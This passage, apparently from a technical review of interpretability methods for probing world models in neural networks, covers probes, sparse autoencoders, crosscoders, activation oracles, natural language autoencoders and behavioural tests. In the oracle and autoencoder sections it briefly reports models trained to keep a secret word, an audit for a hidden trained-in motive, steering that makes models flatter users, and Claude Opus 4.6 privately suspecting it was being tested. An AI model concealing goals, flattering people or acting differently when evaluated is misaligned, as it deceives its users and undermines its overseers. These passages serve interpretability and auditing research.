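Interventions can also test a hypothesis about a whole computation. The researcher writes down an algorithm with an intermediate variable and looks for something in the network that plays the same role. To test the match, the researcher runs the algorithm on one input, the base, but sets the variable to the value it has for another input, the source. The researcher then makes the equivalent change in the network and checks whether the algorithm and the network give the same output. The share of input pairs for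 which they do is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

The variable may be spread over many neurons, so the researcher first trains an invertible map φ that transforms the activations to give the variable its own coordinates. They then swap those coordinates and apply φ⁻¹ to return to the network's activations. The map is usually a rotation, but the underlying theory, causal abstraction, does not require this.

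Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction the test is empty. For any network and any algorithm that solves the same task, some φ gives a perfect match, provided that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are;
- different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer;
- at every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output;
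- the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them;
- the network solves the task.

The swapped values must also come from real inputs, as they do in practice. The activations identify the input, so a complicated enough φ can compute the variable from them. It can then supply activations that lead to the required answer, because every output is reachable. The map itself carries out the algorithm, much as an overly powerful probe could replay an Othello game from a list of moves.

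The proof shows only that such a map exists, but Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The algorithm's variable recorded the order of the names. With a nonlinear φ, accuracy reached 100% on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task at all. The theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes a network that solves its task. When φ was a rotation, accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task.

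The nonlinear maps failed when the test sentences used names absent from the maps' training data. Testing on new material is therefore a useful safeguard, although the theorem does not establish how new the material must be.

It is not clear that researchers have missed much by restricting φ to linear maps. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable nonlinearly. But small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences use clearly nonlinear representations, so the restriction may be less safe for other architectures.

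*Parasite Features* shows that even a linear map can create a false match. Suppose a network has two activations, a and b. Activation a is +1 when an addition needs a carry and −1 when it does not, but the network never uses it. Activation b is normally 0, and a negative value lowers the answer. The invertible map φ(a, b) = (a + b, a), with its first coordinate treated as the carry variable, sends an addition with a carry to (1, 1) and one without to (−1, −1). Replacing the first coordinate of the carry case with that of the no-carry case gives (−1, 1), which φ⁻¹ turns back into a = 1, b = −2. The answer falls, as it should when a carry disappears. The match is false because the swap changed b, not a, and only φ connects the two.

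The researchers found this pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, which adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. Given 27 + 64 and the carry value from 18 + 11, the edited model should answer 81 instead of 91. Rotations alone could not produce this change reliably, but a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates could. When the researchers deleted those two dimensions, the model still got 98.8% of its additions right, compared with 99.12% when they deleted random pairs of dimensions. The model may have compensated for the loss, but it evidently did not need those two dimensions to add.

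The Othello edits are less likely to mislead in this way, because they push the activations along the directions that the probes read. They would mislead only if, for every square on the board, the direction that the probe reads also happened to steer the moves for that square.

### Chess models under attack

Balogh and Jelasity found networks in which an accurate representation of the board seemed to have little connection to the next move. They trained 24 transformers, each with 12 layers and 86 million parameters, on chess games, using six collections of games and four training objectives. Each network then played black in 1,000 games against an attacker that made only legal moves. The attacker won if the network made an illegal move or wrongly announced that the game was over. Each game started from a ten-move opening in the network's own training data.

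The strongest attack tried each legal white move and picked the one after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. The table shows results for networks trained to predict the next token in games of random legal moves.

| Training games | Legal moves in ordinary games | Failures against random play | Failures against strongest attack | Illegal moves under strongest attack |
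|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 96.3% | 95.4% | 99.6% | 84.2% |
| 2 million | 99.1% | 85.4% | 99.9% | 69.5% |
| 10 million | 99.9% | 67.3% | 97.2% | 44.5% |

The last column counts only games that ended with an illegal move. For the network trained on 10 million games, more than half of the failures were wrong announcements that the game had ended, which reflect a less serious gap in its knowledge of how pieces move. Still, a network that plays legally 99.9% of the time broke the rules in 44.5% of these games. A network trained on 16 million human games failed less often against the same attack, in about 39% of games, but it failed in 86% after 60 random opening moves.

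All 24 networks sometimes broke the rules. Another attack tested whether the board mattered by choosing the white move that made a linear board probe most inaccurate. If a network relied on that board, errors in it should lead to illegal moves. Against the network trained on 10 million random games, the attack led to an illegal move in 54% of games, less often than random play did. Only 14% of these illegal moves were legal on the probe's board, so the network usually made a move that the probe's board ruled out.

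Balogh and Jelasity also trained some networks to predict the board and the next move together. For the same collection of games, this raised the probe's accuracy from 95.5% to nearly 100%, but the strongest attack still succeeded 97.6% of the time. They also compared the change in activations that would most improve the probe with the change that would most improve the next prediction, and found that the two were almost at right angles in every network. They conclude that the board has at most a limited causal role.

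That conclusion may be too strong for the networks as a whole. All the probes read the last layer, where the network has nearly finished choosing its move, so the board information there could be left over from earlier layers that did use it. The probes also used fixed colours as labels instead of "mine" and "yours", and may have missed the directions that matter most. Balogh and Jelasity did not edit the board inside the network and check the resulting moves, as the Othello studies did. Their results show that a network whose last layer encodes the board accurately is not guaranteed to make legal moves. The disagreement with the Othello results could come from the layer probed, the labels, the game or the test.

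### Comparing edits across models

When two networks pass an editing test, the sizes of the effects may not be comparable. Zhang pushed the activations of the Atari simulator IRIS by 40 units along a probe's direction, but the scale of activations can differ between networks. In a transformer that normalises its residual stream before each layer, multiplying everything in the stream by ten leaves the outputs unchanged, but the same push of 40 would then have a tenth of the effect. Errors per Othello board are easier to interpret, but they depend on the rules of Othello and have no equivalent in a driving simulator.

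Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RolloutFaith*, compared edits on three models that simulate visual environments. These models use their own predictions as input for later ones, so a real correction to the simulated world should last, a requirement not tested with board games. They edited a model once, ran it for eight more steps, and compared it with an unedited copy given the same actions and random noise.

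They used two kinds of edit. A reference edit replaced the activations with those the model computes from the real next image, which shows how much a correction at that point could achieve. Ten fitted editors computed the correction without that image, and two of them used probe directions to do so. The tasks were Crafter (a survival game), Cartpole (balancing a pole) and CoinRun (a platform game). The table gives improvements over the unedited model in percentage points.

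| Model and task | Reference edit, at once | Reference edit, next eight steps | Best fitted editor, next eight steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND, Crafter | 15.23 | 10.76 | 0.31 |
| DIAMOND, Cartpole | 5.97 | 9.01 | 0.32 |
| DIAMOND, CoinRun | 7.62 | 4.14 | 2.25 |
| DreamerV3, Crafter | 2.71 | 1.24 | 0.32 |
| DreamerV3, Cartpole | 0.52 | 0.92 | 3.22 |
| DreamerV3, CoinRun | 1.06 | 1.20 | 0.38 |
| STORM, Crafter | 8.32 | 3.62 | 2.06 |
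| STORM, Cartpole | 12.05 | 8.90 | 0.66 |
| STORM, CoinRun | 6.17 | 3.35 | 0.44 |

The reference edit helped over the next eight steps in all nine cases, though its benefit shrank with time in five. The fitted editors recovered little of this benefit, and many of their gains were too small to distinguish from zero. A probe-based editor was the best of the ten in four cases, but one such editor made DIAMOND's predictions on Crafter 1.06 points worse. In 25 of the 90 combinations of editor, model and task, the editor helped on validation data but did harm on test data.

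Each task has its own measure of quality, so Yao and colleagues compare scores only within a task. Even then, the models are hard to rank. The edits to DIAMOND change a layer that produces the image, while the edits to DreamerV3 and STORM change the probabilities of the discrete codes that describe the image. DIAMOND's larger gain on Crafter may come from a better place to edit or from worse predictions before the edit.

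The effect of an edit also reaches later steps through different components in each model. To trace it, the researchers restored one component at a time to its unedited value one step after the edit. In DIAMOND, restoring the newest generated image removed most of the later effect. In DreamerV3, the effect survived when they restored the code for the current image but disappeared when they restored the recurrent memory. In STORM, the current code and the transformer's history each carried part of it. A test of the recurrent memory alone would have found the effect in DreamerV3 but could not be run on DIAMOND, which passes forward only its last four images.

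## Tools that would make internal evaluation general

Yao and colleagues compared three world models in one study, but they had to pick a place to edit in each model and fit new editors for every combination of model and task. Other probing methods need similar handwork. Suppose instead that a researcher receives an unfamiliar network and wants to know whether it tracks some part of its environment. A tool that could answer this for any network would have to meet six requirements:

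- It accepts networks of any width and depth.
- It chooses the layer, position and component to read by a rule fixed in advance, because trying everything and reporting the best score favours larger networks.
- It needs few or no labels for the state. A program can label Othello boards by the million, but nobody has such a program for videos of real kitchens.
- It reports a floor, the score that simple features of the same input would reach.
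- It tests whether the network uses the variable, as well as whether the variable is readable.
- Someone has checked it on an architecture other than the one it was built on.

A careful researcher can compare a linear probe against a baseline and run an editing test, but the probe needs labeled data, and the researcher has to train a new one for every network.

### Sparse autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input after squeezing it through an intermediate code. A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector h from the network under study and computes a much longer code z, in which nearly every entry is 0. It then rebuilds the vector as b + Dz. Each column of the matrix D is a direction in activation space, called a feature, and the matching entry of z gives its strength. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic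 Interpretability in NLP*, survey 138 studies of the method and give a common training objective as the average of

‖h − b − Dz‖² + λΩ(z).

The first term measures reconstruction error, and the second penalises codes with many active entries. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the K largest entries of z, and training needs no labels in either case.

Researchers hope that the network combines only a few meaningful directions at a time, so that a sparse code will separate them. In Othello-GPT, one feature might then mean "C4 is mine". The training objective doesn't guarantee this. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment on artificial data built from 128 known features, in which an autoencoder with 20 active entries recovered 98.4% of them and one with 50 recovered 23.4%. For a real network, nobody knows the right number of active entries in advance.

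The features an autoencoder learns also depend on the random seed used in training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B. Runs that differed only in the seed shared 30% of their features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement in GPT-2's residual stream, where they trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each. They counted a feature as reappearing if another run had a direction whose cosine similarity with it was at least 0.7. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Many features reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group almost never did.

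Gerasimov and colleagues found that deleting unstable features did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than deleting stable ones, even when they deleted four times as many unstable features to allow for their being active less often. The unstable features of different runs also span much the same region of activation space, but their individual directions differ, so each run seems to describe that region with different axes. This doesn't affect a linear probe, because it can weight any combination of axes. A state variable could therefore be readable in every run without having its own feature in any of them, so failing to find a "C4 is mine" feature is weak evidence that a network does not track C4.

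Finding the right feature requires either some labelled boards or a language model that guesses each feature's meaning from the inputs that activate it. These guesses also need a baseline for comparison. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite work in which automatic explanations scored about as well on networks with random weights as on trained ones in several of the settings tested.

If the researcher already knows which variable to look for, a plain direction in the original activations may work better than autoencoder features. One benchmark in the survey tests how well each method steers Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards replying in a chosen language. A direction taken from the difference between average activations scored 84.5, and the same calculation on autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, which may explain part of the gap. On classification, one study found that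 autoencoder features beat the network's activations at the last token. In another, their advantage shrank once the ordinary probe could also use the other tokens.

The stitching maps described earlier can transfer an autoencoder to a second network, but it loses accuracy. When Chen and colleagues transferred one from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model to the 9-billion-parameter one, the share of variance it left unexplained rose from 0.21 to 0.42. Part of the loss is unavoidable, because the transferred features can span no more dimensions than the smaller model has.

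### Crosscoders

A crosscoder learns one code for two networks at once. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, were the first to use it on networks with different architectures. The crosscoder receives both networks' activations for the same text, x_A and x_B, and has a separate encoder for each. It averages the two encoders' outputs, keeps the largest entries as the code z, and rebuilds each vector with a separate decoder. Leaving out constants, training minimises

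‖x_A − D_A z‖² + ‖x_B − D_B z‖².

The networks can differ in width, and no labels are needed. If they split text into tokens differently, the researcher has to match up stretches of text before pairing the activations.

Every feature now has two directions, d_A in the first network and d_B in the second. The usual way to tell whether it is shared is to compare their lengths,

R = ‖d_A‖ / (‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖).

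A value near 0.5 means the feature helps to rebuild both networks' activations, and a value near 1 or 0 means it helps with only one network's. "Shared" therefore means that a single number per input is useful for describing both networks, even though the feature's directions in the two networks may have nothing in common.

Separately trained networks have unrelated coordinates, so a cosine near zero between a feature's two directions is expected even when both networks share the feature. This affects how to read *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026), which compared a mixture of experts with a dense model. Many features counted as shared by the length test had a cosine near zero, and the paper takes this as a sign that crosscoders overestimate what networks have in common.

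There is better evidence for a bias towards shared features. When Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B, the 500 features most specific to Llama had an average R of 0.89 and the 500 most specific to Qwen averaged 0.17, so even these features contributed something to the other model. They built a version that reserves some features for each network alone. To test it, they made artificial activations for two simulated networks from 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one network. They also put the second network's concepts through a random change of coordinates. The new version found more of the 102 than the standard one, but it usually produced more false positives, including some shared concepts that it assigned to one network. In a comparison of world models, that mistake would make a board variable look absent from a network that has it.

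They also tried the method on GPT-OSS-20B, a mixture-of-experts model, paired with a Qwen3 model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They checked the features they report by steering the models. These features all concern behaviour, such as refusing to reproduce copyrighted text, rather than the state of an environment.

One of their experiments suggests how a crosscoder could help with world models. They took a direction that makes Llama flatter its users, found the shared features closest to it, and averaged the matching Qwen directions, weighted by closeness. Adding this average to Qwen's activations made Qwen flatter users in a similar way. The same method could transfer a board probe to a second network without any labels for that network.

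A related design, the universal autoencoder, computes the code from one network at a time and uses it to rebuild the activations of every network in the set. The researcher can then analyze one network without running the others. In both designs, a network left out of the original training still needs its own encoder and decoder.

### Decoders that answer in words

Another approach is to train a language model to take activations as part of its prompt and answer questions about them. Pan and colleagues named this task LatentQA in 2024. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders on a much wider mix of examples and called them activation oracles. An oracle is a copy of the model under study with a small set of extra trainable weights. Its prompt gives the number of the layer the activations came from, a row of placeholder tokens and a question in ordinary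 English. After the oracle's second layer, each placeholder's vector h becomes

h + ‖h‖ v/‖v‖,

where v is an activation vector from the model under study. Scaling v to the length of h keeps the sum within a range the oracle can handle.

The training set had about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about the instructions a model was given, and some were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review is positive. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations, which requires no labels and works with any text. Training took 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 GPU-hours on a faster chip for Llama-3.3-70B.

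Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on twenty versions of Gemma, each trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. In another test, the oracle had to state a fact that a model had learned about an invented person, using a prompt that contained only the person's name. It was right about 14% of the time on open models, compared with 5% for an untrained copy. The researchers had too little data to train a linear probe for comparison, though linear probes had reached only 25% on a related dataset.

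An oracle may reconstruct the input text from the activations and work out the answer from that text, which researchers call text inversion. An oracle that knew the rules of Othello could recover the moves and replay the game. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg allow only simple probes for this reason, and an oracle, as a language model with billions of parameters, is far from simple. The secret-word test avoids the problem because the word does not appear in the text. No such test is possible for an Othello board, because the moves always determine the board.

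An oracle should at least beat a language model that reads the text itself. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, asking why Qwen3-8B was about to change course in its reasoning. The original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 when given only the last activation and 2.10 when given the last 50. The second score was higher than Qwen3-8B's own score when it was given the same question and the full text.

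Bauer and colleagues also improved the oracle's training. They added questions about a model's later reasoning, chosen to be hard to answer from the text so far, and gave the oracle five neighbouring layers instead of one. Its average score on their new set of tests, adjusted so that guessing scores 0, rose from 0.244 to 0.435. But oracles trained further for particular tasks never did better than simple linear probes.

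### Moving a decoder to another model

The method for training an oracle carries over to other models more easily than a trained oracle does. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, trained the first oracle for a hybrid language model, Qwen3.6-27B, after making some changes to the training program. On the secret-word task, the oracle was right 6% of the time with activations from halfway through the model and 41% of the time with activations from three-quarters of the way through. They chose the depth by testing which one gave the most correct answers, and that test requires labels.

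A newer method, used in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), avoids the choice by copying activations from every layer of the model into the corresponding layer of the oracle. Because the oracle needs a matching layer for each of the model's layers, this version is even more closely tied to one architecture.

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) describes a decoder that several models can share. An adapter converts each model's activations into a sequence of vectors that the decoder can read like tokens. The adapter first learns to help the decoder reproduce the original text, then to help it answer questions about the text. The table compares the answers by BERTScore, which measures how close they are in meaning to the correct answers.

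| Decoder | Activations from Llama-3.1-8B | Activations from Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| The same model, fully trained | 0.379 | 0.344 |
| Qwen3-4B, fully trained for Llama | 0.369 | – |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on the other model's activations, with a new adapter | 0.346 | 0.347 |
| LatentQA | 0.370 | 0.327 |
| Activation oracle | 0.362 | 0.234 |

The third row is the most relevant to a general tool. It shows that a decoder trained on one model could stay fixed and work on another with little or no loss, given a new adapter. The same Qwen decoder, retrained each time, also worked on activations from Gemma and Yi models. The questions are about the text rather than the model, so they can be reused too. However, each model and layer needs its own trained adapter. All the models were transformers, and no input was longer than 64 tokens.

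The paper includes a useful control that tests the trained decoder without any activations. The decoder still did fairly well on classification, because it had learned what the answers tend to look like, but it did much worse at stating particular facts. A shared decoder that relied on such patterns could seem to find the same world model in several networks, and only this kind of control would reveal the mistake.

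### Detecting an invented answer

Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often answer even when they have little information. Torrielli and colleagues tested whether asking an oracle how sure it is helps. They found no useful signal in the stated confidence of any of the four oracles they tested, which were right on 17% to 65% of secret-word samples. In one example, where the hidden word was "blue", the oracle reported 100% confidence in both a right answer and a wrong one.

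Asking the same question repeatedly works better. When Torrielli and colleagues drew twenty answers at random, the right answer in that example came up 75% of the time and the wrong one 10%. Bauer and colleagues kept only the cases where at least eight of ten sampled answers agreed. This raised the share of correct answers from 46.6% to 94.3% but left only 19.4% of the cases.

The best method was to give the oracle a list of possible answers and compare the probability it assigned to each. This more than doubled accuracy on one oracle and separated right from wrong answers most clearly on all four. The method suits world models well, since a square on an Othello board, for example, can only be mine, yours or empty.

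Consistent answers can still be wrong, because a decoder may repeat the same guess whatever activations it receives. To rule this out, the researcher can swap in activations from another input and see whether the answer changes to match. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) uses this check with a fixed list of candidate concepts. For Othello, the two inputs could be games that differ in the colour of a single disc.

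An oracle's failure to mention a variable is also ambiguous, because the activation may still contain it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) separates what an activation contains from what an oracle can put into words, and describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts.

### Explanations trained by reconstruction

Natural language autoencoders work without questions and answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how two copies of the model under study are trained together. One copy turns an activation vector h into a short written explanation, and the other tries to rebuild h from the explanation alone. The first is rewarded when the squared distance between h and the rebuilt vector is small. Both copies first learn from summaries that Claude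 wrote of the text leading up to each activation, because the explanations are nonsense without this step. After training, the rebuilt vectors accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

This method can test whether the model uses what an explanation describes. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the explanation of its activations at the end of that line mentioned a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit in the explanation to a mouse and its carrots to cheese, rebuilt the activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's own activations. About half the time, the model changed its rhyme as intended. They also gave the tool to an AI agent that had to find the cause of misbehavior that had been trained into a model. The explanations helped the agent, while sparse autoencoders did not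 reliably help.

However, many of the statements in these explanations are false. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 was right in 64% of its claims about a text's theme, but in only 28% of those about people or things and 24% of those about details, which make up almost all of a description of a world state. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models and found that the text did not support 76% to 93% of the claims. Even so, a different language model, given only the explanation, could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

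More training on reconstruction does not fix this. In three models that Lek and colleagues trained themselves, unsupported claims and badly written passages became more common as reconstruction improved. The Alignment Forum post describes a test that started from deliberately false summaries. The finished explanations were still 99.3% implausible, but the rebuilt activations accounted for 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for the ordinary version. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a good reconstruction proves only that an explanation contains enough information to recover the activation. False sentences can carry that information if the two copies learn a shared code.

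Reconstruction can also fail to reward a true statement. Lek and colleagues prove that the best achievable reward depends only on the average of the activations that fit an explanation. Suppose that "mine" and "yours" push Othello-GPT's activations in exactly opposite directions and that "empty" has no effect. Saying that a square is occupied rules out one of three possibilities but doesn't change the average, so the statement gets no reward. They propose a new objective based on the whole range of matching activations. This objective kept most of the gain in useful information and slowed the growth of false claims.

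An outside reader tests an explanation better than the partner trained alongside the explainer. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication* (2026) tests whether a reader given the explanation ranks a true account above closely matched false ones, and compares the result with the reader's score when the explanations are shuffled. Lek and colleagues measure how much more probable the right answer becomes with the right explanation than with one from a similar text, such as "Bob lent Alice a book" instead of "Alice lent Bob a book". The same test would show whether an explanation of an Othello network distinguishes two nearly identical boards.

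### Symbols from a video model

All these decoders bring a language model's own knowledge into the measurement. Liu (2026), in *Probing the Latent World*, tries to avoid that with a much simpler readout for V-JEPA 2, the video model whose grasp of physics other researchers have probed. The method learns eight reference vectors, e₁ to e₈, from the model's activations z and replaces each activation with the number of the nearest one,

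s = argmin ‖z − eₖ‖.

A video clip then becomes a sequence of symbols from 1 to 8. Training uses no labels and leaves V-JEPA 2 unchanged.

Liu compared pairs of human actions that differ in the angle of the grip, the shape of the object or the timing of the movement. In every pair, the symbols occurred with different frequencies for the two actions, and chance is a very unlikely explanation. But the differences were small. The symbols carried 0.036 to 0.117 bits of information about which action a clip showed. Liu gives this as 1.2% to 3.9% of the 3 bits that eight symbols can carry. A choice between two actions contains at most 1 bit, so 4% to 12% is a fairer figure, though still low.

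Any structure in the symbols could come equally from the videos or from V-JEPA 2. Two kinds of action often differ in background, lighting and camera angle, so grouping the raw pixels might also separate them. Liu argues that the structure must come from V-JEPA 2, because the readout has no information about actions, but the experiment's control was random noise, which has no such differences. An untrained copy of V-JEPA 2 would have been a more informative baseline.

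### How the tools measure up

| Tool | What a new network requires | Labels for the state | Floor or control | Test of use | Tried on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | a new dictionary for each layer | to find the right feature | random weights | editing features | many language models |
| Crosscoder | a new joint dictionary | to find the right feature | artificial data with known concepts | steering | transformers, including a mixture of experts |
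| Activation oracle | a new oracle | none | a model that reads the text | none | transformers and one hybrid |
| Shared decoder | a new adapter for each layer | none | the decoder without activations | none | four families of transformers |
| Natural language autoencoder | a new pair of models | none | mismatched explanations | editing the explanation | transformers |
| Discrete symbols | new reference vectors | to interpret the symbols | random noise | none | one video encoder |

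The column on labels is the most encouraging. A researcher would still need some labels to check the results for a new kind of state, but far fewer than for training a probe.

None of these tools comes with a tested rule for where in the network to read. This mattered in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' audit, where explanations from just before the middle of the model mentioned the hidden motive but those from two-thirds of the way through did not. The crosscoder studies used middle layers by convention, which is reasonable for language models but gives no guidance for a diffusion model or a recurrent memory.

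### Common software

Software solves the simpler half of the problem, getting access to the activations. TransformerLens loads many open language models into one shared format, so the residual stream after layer 5 has the same name in GPT-2 as in Llama. NNsight lets a script read or change activations while a network runs, and it works with almost any network written in PyTorch, the most widely used library for neural networks. But it keeps the original developer's names for the network's parts, so a script for one architecture usually needs changes for another. Yao and colleagues mention a newer tool, WorldModelLens, for inspecting a world model's representations at successive steps of a prediction.

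These programs make a replication easier and less prone to error, but they cannot ensure that layer 5 of one network is equivalent to layer 5 of another. Giving both layers the same name may lead researchers to assume they are.

### Networks with known answers

To test a tool, a researcher needs networks in which the right answer is already known. Tracr, a compiler that DeepMind released in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so each variable in the program has a known place in the activations. InterpBench, from 2024, is a collection of transformers trained to follow known algorithms, which makes their weights more like those of ordinary transformers than Tracr's are.

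In other test cases, researchers know only part of the answer in advance. The secret-word models have a known secret, but nobody chose where in the network it would be. Torrielli and colleagues added forty secret-word models, for two larger models, so that researchers can compare oracles on more than one architecture. Jiralerspong and Bricken's artificial activations contain known concepts but don't come from a network, so they cannot show whether a network uses a concept. The concepts also point in random directions, so the activations are probably tidier than those of a trained network.

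A test suite for world models could combine these ideas with cases from earlier sections. It might include three versions each of a transformer, a recurrent network and a diffusion model. In each design, one version would use a stored board to choose its output, one would store the same board without using it, and one would store only the list of moves. A general tool should distinguish the three versions in every design, including a design its makers had not seen. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's artificial cart-and-pole model, which has an exact state but makes faulty predictions, would be a good fourth case.

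### Closed weights

All of these tools need a model's activations, but the companies that make the strongest models do not release the weights needed to compute them. Customers receive only text and sometimes the probabilities of a few tokens. Almost everything outsiders know about the internals of these models comes from the developers.

Even when researchers from several institutions worked together on activation oracles, three authors from Anthropic ran all the experiments on Claude Haiku 3.5. The Claude oracle answered correctly for about 35% of the invented people, compared with about 14% for the open models. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that Claude may have stored the facts differently or that differences in training the oracle may explain the gap, but outsiders cannot run the experiment that would decide between these explanations.

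In 2026, outside researchers can study large open models with some of the developers' own tools. Anthropic released its training code for natural language autoencoders, trained versions for Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters, and a website for trying them out. This let Lek and colleagues repeat the work and find out how many of the claims were unsupported. Their scores on open models came close to those Anthropic reported for Claude, but the comparison is approximate because Anthropic had not released its evaluation code. The findings about Claude Opus 4.6, including signs that it suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested, rest on Anthropic's own experiments.

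A developer could allow more outside checking by sharing stored activations instead of weights. The shared decoder in *Universal Activation Verbalizer* was trained on stored activations, without the original model running alongside it, and linear probes and crosscoders can be trained the same way. The developer could run a fixed set of inputs, such as Othello games or place names, through a closed model and share the activations with evaluators, who would supply their own labels and baselines. The evaluators would have to trust that the activations came from that model. They could test only what can be read from the activations, because editing experiments require the running model.

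## Testing a world model from behaviour alone

Behavioural tests need only a system's inputs and outputs, so an evaluator can run them on a closed model whose activations are unavailable. The evaluator can also give the same test to a transformer, a recurrent network or a person. Balogh and Jelasity's attacks on chess networks were a test of this kind. But very different internal workings can produce the same outputs, so a useful test needs questions that a system without a world model would probably get wrong.

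### Why legal moves are not enough

The usual behavioural test of a game-playing network is to count how often its next move is legal. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, show that a model can score highly on this test while ignoring the game. Their example is a simplified Connect-4, in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A model that picks a column at random makes a legal move whenever no column is full. On a board with 1,000 rows, its move is legal in more than 99% of positions.

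A better test models the world as a deterministic finite automaton, which has a finite list of states and a rule that gives the next state for each state and input. An invalid input leads to a "reject" state with no way out. Board games fit this description, and so does a street map, where each turn takes a driver from one intersection to another.

The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, implies that in an automaton with no redundant states, two histories lead to the same state exactly when they allow the same continuations. A researcher can therefore test whether a model tracks the state by comparing the continuations it accepts after different histories.

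A Connect-4 board with two columns (L and R) and three rows shows how this works. After the moves LL, the left column holds two discs and the right column none. After LR, each column holds one. Both positions allow either column next, so a test of single moves can't tell them apart. But two more discs fit in the left column after LR, and only one fits after LL. The shortest sequences that are valid after LR but not after LL form the Myhill–Nerode boundary between the two positions. There are six:

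LL, LRL, RLL, LRRL, RLRL, RRLL.

Vafa and colleagues turn this into two tests. The distinction test uses histories that lead to different states. Its recall is the share of the true boundary that the model accepts after the first history and rejects after the second. Its precision is the share of the model's boundary that is correct. The compression test uses histories that lead to the same state, such as LR and RL, and checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after both.

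The random-column model accepts every continuation of every history. It passes the compression test for LR and RL, but it identifies none of the six boundary sequences, so its recall is 0. A model that accepted LL after LR but not after RL would fail the compression test, because LR and RL lead to the same board.

Language models give every token some probability, so the researchers counted a token as accepted if its probability was above 0.01. Because they could not check every continuation, they tested compression by sampling 30 continuations after one history in each pair. The pair failed if the model rejected any of them after the other history.

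### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions between taxi pick-up and drop-off points in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections. Each sequence gave the start, the destination and a list of compass directions. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with street lengths varied to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks. For the first network, 97% of routes between new pairs of points were the shortest possible.

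| Training routes | Legal next turn | Linear probe for location | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A probe on the last layer of the shortest-route network correctly identified the taxi's current intersection 91% of the time. But when two routes led to the same intersection with the same destination ahead, the network allowed the same continuations after both only 10% of the time. Its choices therefore depended on the route taken as well as the location.

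The compression test is strict, however. With 30 continuations of, say, 40 directions each, the network could be inconsistent on any of 1,200 directions for every pair of routes. A network that was inconsistent on one direction in 1,700 would fail on about half the pairs. When the researchers compared only the next direction, the random-walk network scored 100%.

The results also depend on the threshold. A network trained on shortest routes may correctly give a legal detour a probability below 0.01, but the test counts this as rejecting a real street. In a smaller run, lowering the threshold to 0.0001 raised the random-walk network's compression from 0.46 to 0.79, while both its distinction scores stayed at 0.97 or above. Vafa and colleagues conclude that none of the networks has a coherent map at any threshold. This seems fair for the two shortest-route networks, whose distinction scores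 never reached 0.5, but harsh for the random-walk network.

A separate experiment, which does not depend on a threshold, tested the networks with detours. The researchers replaced some of each network's turns with other legal turns, chosen at random, and checked whether the rest of the route was valid. A driver with a map could have handled any of these detours easily. With 10% of turns replaced, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 8% for the shortest-route network and stayed at 100% for the random-walk network. With three-quarters of turns replaced, 74% of the random-walk network's routes were still valid.

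### The two Othello networks again

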